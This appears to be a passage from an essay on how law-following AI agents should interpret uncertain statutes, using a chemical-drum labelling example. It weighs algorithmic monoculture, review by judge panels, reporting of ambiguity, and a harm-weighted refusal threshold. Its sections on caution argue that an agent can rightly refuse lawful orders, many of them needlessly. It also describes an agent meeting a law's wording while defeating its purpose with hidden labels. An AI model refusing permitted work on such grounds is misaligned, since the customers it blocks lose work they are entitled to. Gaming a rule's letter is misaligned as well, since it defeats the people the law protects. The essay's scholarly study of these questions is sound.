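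Telling agents to disagree may work less well than using different models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment in which models made much more similar choices than people did when neither had a reason to agree or disagree. Models were far better than people at coordinating on one choice but far worse at choosing differently from one another.

These experiments give good reason not to assume that agents from different companies are independent. But none of them measures how often models share a mistake about a statute's purpose, so we can't use them to determine which row of the table applies to the label rule.

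### Whether a single model is worse

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that a more accurate algorithm can improve decisions when one legal body uses it but lower the overall quality of decisions when all legal bodies do. The concern is that they would all overlook the same details and set dangerous precedents.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think worries about many decision-makers using the same algorithm are often exaggerated. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that a candidate rejected by one firm's algorithm will never find work if every firm uses it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that a variety of algorithms brings in more information, but note that a developer could, if practical,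 combine several into one system that does at least as well. A single system might also make faults easier to find, because every outcome comes from the same source.

The point about finding faults applies well to statutes. If 100 agents share a misreading of the label rule, one court ruling and one update could correct them all, whereas ten independent misreadings might need ten corrections. But the point about jobs doesn't apply, because there is no fixed number of permitted shipments. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, candidates have a better chance when firms use different algorithms. An agent that refuses whenever an action seems too likely to be illegal works the same way. If all distributors use the same agent, a customer whose order it wrongly refuses can't buy from another distributor.

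If one district judge's ruling bound every law-following agent, courts could create the same uniformity even when developers used many different models. In Question 9 of their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues expect pressure on judges to increase as agents do more important work. They also think such a system would magnify one judge's unusual legal philosophy even if every judge acted in good faith. They propose panels of three randomly chosen district judges. This has a precedent in certain election cases, which Congress assigned to three-judge panels because those cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

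A panel protects well against rare views, since a reading that 10% of judges hold wins a majority on only 2.8% of random panels. But when most judges make the same mistake, a panel is slightly more likely to adopt it than a single judge is. In either case all the agents follow one ruling, so quick review by a higher court is important.

### Judging an agent by how it handles doubt

The argument for a different standard starts from the fact that an agent, unlike a judge, can often ask someone or find a way to comply under every plausible reading. Since nobody can measure how often an agent is right about purpose, and some mistakes do much more damage than others, we should judge it by whether it recognises doubt, reports it and acts with more care when more is at stake.

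Models often leave doubt out of their answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one without mentioning the rest. To comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible is arguably a borderline case, and a librarian who received only a yes or no about it would not learn why the question is difficult. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe research on the US tax agency's automated assistant, which makes people answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers who rely on the result may learn only later that courts disagree.

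One solution is for the agent to show the competing readings side by side, each with a short explanation. For the drums, it could tell the manager that the rule's place in the excise chapter suggests a tax purpose, while the committee reports describe a poisoning. The agent could also test a case against several paraphrases of the same rule and refer it to a person if the answers differ, a method Gur-Arieh and colleagues take from content moderation. Models' answers about insurance claims often changed with the wording of the question, and this method would use that weakness as a warning.

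He and colleagues propose a similar signal. They imagine reasonable interpreters whose readings rely on the rule's text, have legal or practical support and don't contradict themselves. If those interpreters reach widely different conclusions, the rule probably needs clarifying. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that He's group treats disagreement as something to remove. They argue that disagreement about a vague moral principle may reflect several defensible positions, and that agreement among all the models could be worse because it would hide that fact. The objection seems weaker for a statute like the label rule, since people need to know what to put on a drum. It is still a good reason for an agent to report the disagreement before anyone resolves it.

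Referring hard cases to a person works only if it is the right person. Lawfare's proceedings mention "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation limits an algorithm's role in favour of unaided human decisions, depending on factors such as uncertainty and the user's expertise. On the dispatch desk, the obvious person to ask is the manager, who is the one who wants to ship the drums. A company lawyer would be better, though O'Keefe and colleagues warn that consulting a lawyer about every legal question would make agents much less efficient. A JOLT Digest article on human oversight of AI also argues that the mere presence of a person isn't enough.

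An agent could also be judged by its design instead of its readings. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which developers would have to build in features such as points where the agent needs confirmation to continue, and logs that can show how it strayed from its instructions. If the logs were missing or selective, a court could hold this against whoever controlled them. An auditor can check for these features without knowing what any statute means, which makes this standard much easier to apply than one based on accuracy. But an agent could meet it and still misread the label rule. If the manager then confirmed the shipment, the log would record who made the mistake but would not prevent it.

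### How likely a duty has to be

Caution weighted by harm can be stated exactly. Let *p* be the probability that the label rule imposes a duty that the shipment would break. If the agent refuses and there was no such duty, the needless refusal costs *c*. If it ships and there was a duty, the breach does harm *h*. A refusal that turns out to be right costs nothing in this calculation, because the company had no right to ship the drums unlabelled. The expected costs are

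refuse: (1 − *p*)*c*

ship: *ph*.

Refusing is better when *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *h*).

If a breach does nine times as much harm as a needless refusal, the agent should treat the duty as binding whenever the probability that it applies is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two are equally harmful, and 1% if a breach is 99 times as harmful.

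The threshold closely resembles the Learned Hand formula in negligence law, which the JOLT Digest article applies to human oversight. The formula says that someone should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. If we treat refusal as the precaution, the agent should refuse when *c* is less than *ph*, or when *p* is above 1/9 (11%) in the same example. This differs slightly from the threshold's answer because the Hand formula always includes the burden of the precaution, while the threshold includes it only when the refusal was needless.

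The agent could also ask a reliable lawyer. If asking carries a loss of 0.2 in the same units, the agent should ship when *p* is below about 2%, refuse only when it is above 80%, and ask in between. These thresholds assume that the lawyer is right. Having someone write the labels by hand might carry an even smaller loss.

How well the rule works depends on the agent's calibration. If the agent puts the probability at 5% when it is really 20%, it will ship at an expected loss of 1.8, when refusing would have had an expected loss of 0.8. Developers could check calibration by testing the agent on invented statutes with a known purpose, or by seeing whether it is less confident where judges disagree.

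Even well-calibrated estimates can be unfair. Lawfare's proceedings describe an agent that learns that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a request from a man that it would have granted to a woman. Relying on the estimate might conflict with discrimination law even if the estimate is accurate on average.

An AI henchman also weighs consequences, but it considers the penalties its principal might face, while this rule considers harm to the people the law protects, and only when the agent doubts whether a duty exists. An agent that is certain of the duty always refuses. But the difference could disappear in practice if the principal chooses the numbers. If a manager insists that a delay would be 19 times worse than a breach, the threshold rises to 95%, and an agent that is 90% sure the shipment is illegal would then send it. Someone other than the principal should therefore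 decide how bad each outcome is, or at least set a ceiling on the threshold. For core prohibitions such as those on violence and political persecution, weighing consequences at all seems wrong.

Adding more agents doesn't by itself change the threshold. If 100 agents share a reading, a needless refusal and a breach both do 100 times as much harm, so *c*/(*c* + *h*) stays the same. The threshold should fall only if many simultaneous breaches are worse than the same number spread over time, for example if more drivers were poisoned at once than a hospital could treat. Simultaneous refusals could also do disproportionate damage, such as leaving a region without a chemical needed to treat its water, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

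### What caution costs

With a threshold of 10%, most of an agent's refusals could be needless. Suppose it faces 1,000 decisions, each with a 15% chance of a breach. It refuses all of them, which prevents about 150 breaches and blocks about 850 lawful actions. Given the figures in the example, refusing is worthwhile because it avoids harm worth 1,350 and causes harm worth 850. But the customers behind the 850 lawful orders will see an agent that is usually wrong when it refuses, and some companies may switch to one that refuses less.

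Developers already face this trade-off. Lawfare's proceedings describe over-refusal, which makes a system less useful without making anyone safer, and under-refusal, which lets it help with foreseeable harm. How well developers balance the two may determine whether people accept law-following agents. Sometimes both errors can be deadly. An autonomous weapon with loose targeting rules will kill civilians, while one that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can endanger the soldiers who depend on it.

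Caution also changes how strictly the law applies. In Question 7 of their agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, for at least some laws, an agent should probably sometimes be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful. One reason is that it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts. Another comes from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials sometimes adopt broad rules because they are easy to draft and administer, without anyone expecting full enforcement.

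Automatic compliance could make such rules much harsher. Workshop participants noted that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They also discussed how, under the European Union's data protection law, rules that authorities rarely apply could start to have serious effects the legislature never intended if automated monitoring of the whole internet replaced selective enforcement. An agent that refuses at 10% goes further than perfect enforcement, because it also enforces duties that probably don't exist.

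If the circuits split and only two of six read the label rule as a safety measure, an agent that doesn't check where each drum is going might put the chance of a binding duty to drivers at one in three and refuse everywhere. The two stricter circuits would then in effect set the rule for the whole country, although most courts disagree with them. This is an argument for requiring agents to find out which court's reading applies before they use any threshold, and for letting them act on a binding ruling without adding caution of their own.

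### Textualist and purposivist agents

An agent's estimate of *p* depends on how it reads statutes. Participants at the workshop asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist, and how it should resolve trade-offs a law makes between groups such as consumers and corporations. According to the proceedings, someone has to make these choices explicitly when designing the agent, and the public has to be comfortable with the agent applying them automatically on a large scale.

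Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an AI agent faces a serious problem whether it follows the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that optimises for the letter may look for an action that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. If told to ship the drums at once, it might have tiny labels stuck underneath them, where no fire crew could read them. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out each rule's purpose. Hernandez Delgado thinks this takes moral and social judgment and so leads back to value alignment, the attempt to give AI systems good values. O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed law-following partly to avoid disagreements over whose values those should be.

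The objection to purposivism is only partly right, because what a legislature wanted is often a question of fact. An agent can learn from the preamble to the 1869 Act that the pens were meant to stop disease, without having a view on whether sheep deserve protection. Values matter more when the record supports two purposes, as judges' disagreements suggest. A purposivist agent can also be too lenient. If it decides that the label rule exists to make drums traceable, it might conclude that an electronic tag serves as well as a label and send the drums out unlabelled. A developer could guard against this by letting the agent use purpose to add a duty but never to remove one that the text plainly imposes, though the agent would then refuse more often.

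At least one developer has chosen a purposivist reading of its own rules. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes a document that governs Anthropic's Claude models, in which Anthropic says it wants Claude to use "its best interpretation of the spirit of the document". This approach is easier to defend for a company's own document than for a statute. If Claude misreads the document, Anthropic can explain what it meant or rewrite it, whereas the legislators who passed a statute may have disagreed with one another or died long ago.

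The threshold makes it less important to choose a single method. An agent can give some weight to both, like a judge who is unsure of her own theory. If it gives 85% to textualism, which suggests a tax measure, and 15% to purposivism, which suggests driver safety, the probability of a duty to protect drivers is about 15%. With a threshold of 10%, the agent refuses to ship even though it leans heavily towards textualism. If a breach were no worse than a needless refusal, the threshold would be 50% and the agent would ship. The choice between methods therefore matters most when the two mistakes are about equally bad, and much less when one of them could poison someone.

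A developer who sets the weights is still choosing how to interpret the statute, but outsiders would find that choice harder to notice than a plain instruction to follow the text. If the developer published the weights and the costs used to set the threshold, a regulator or court could object to them before the agent applied them to thousands of shipments.
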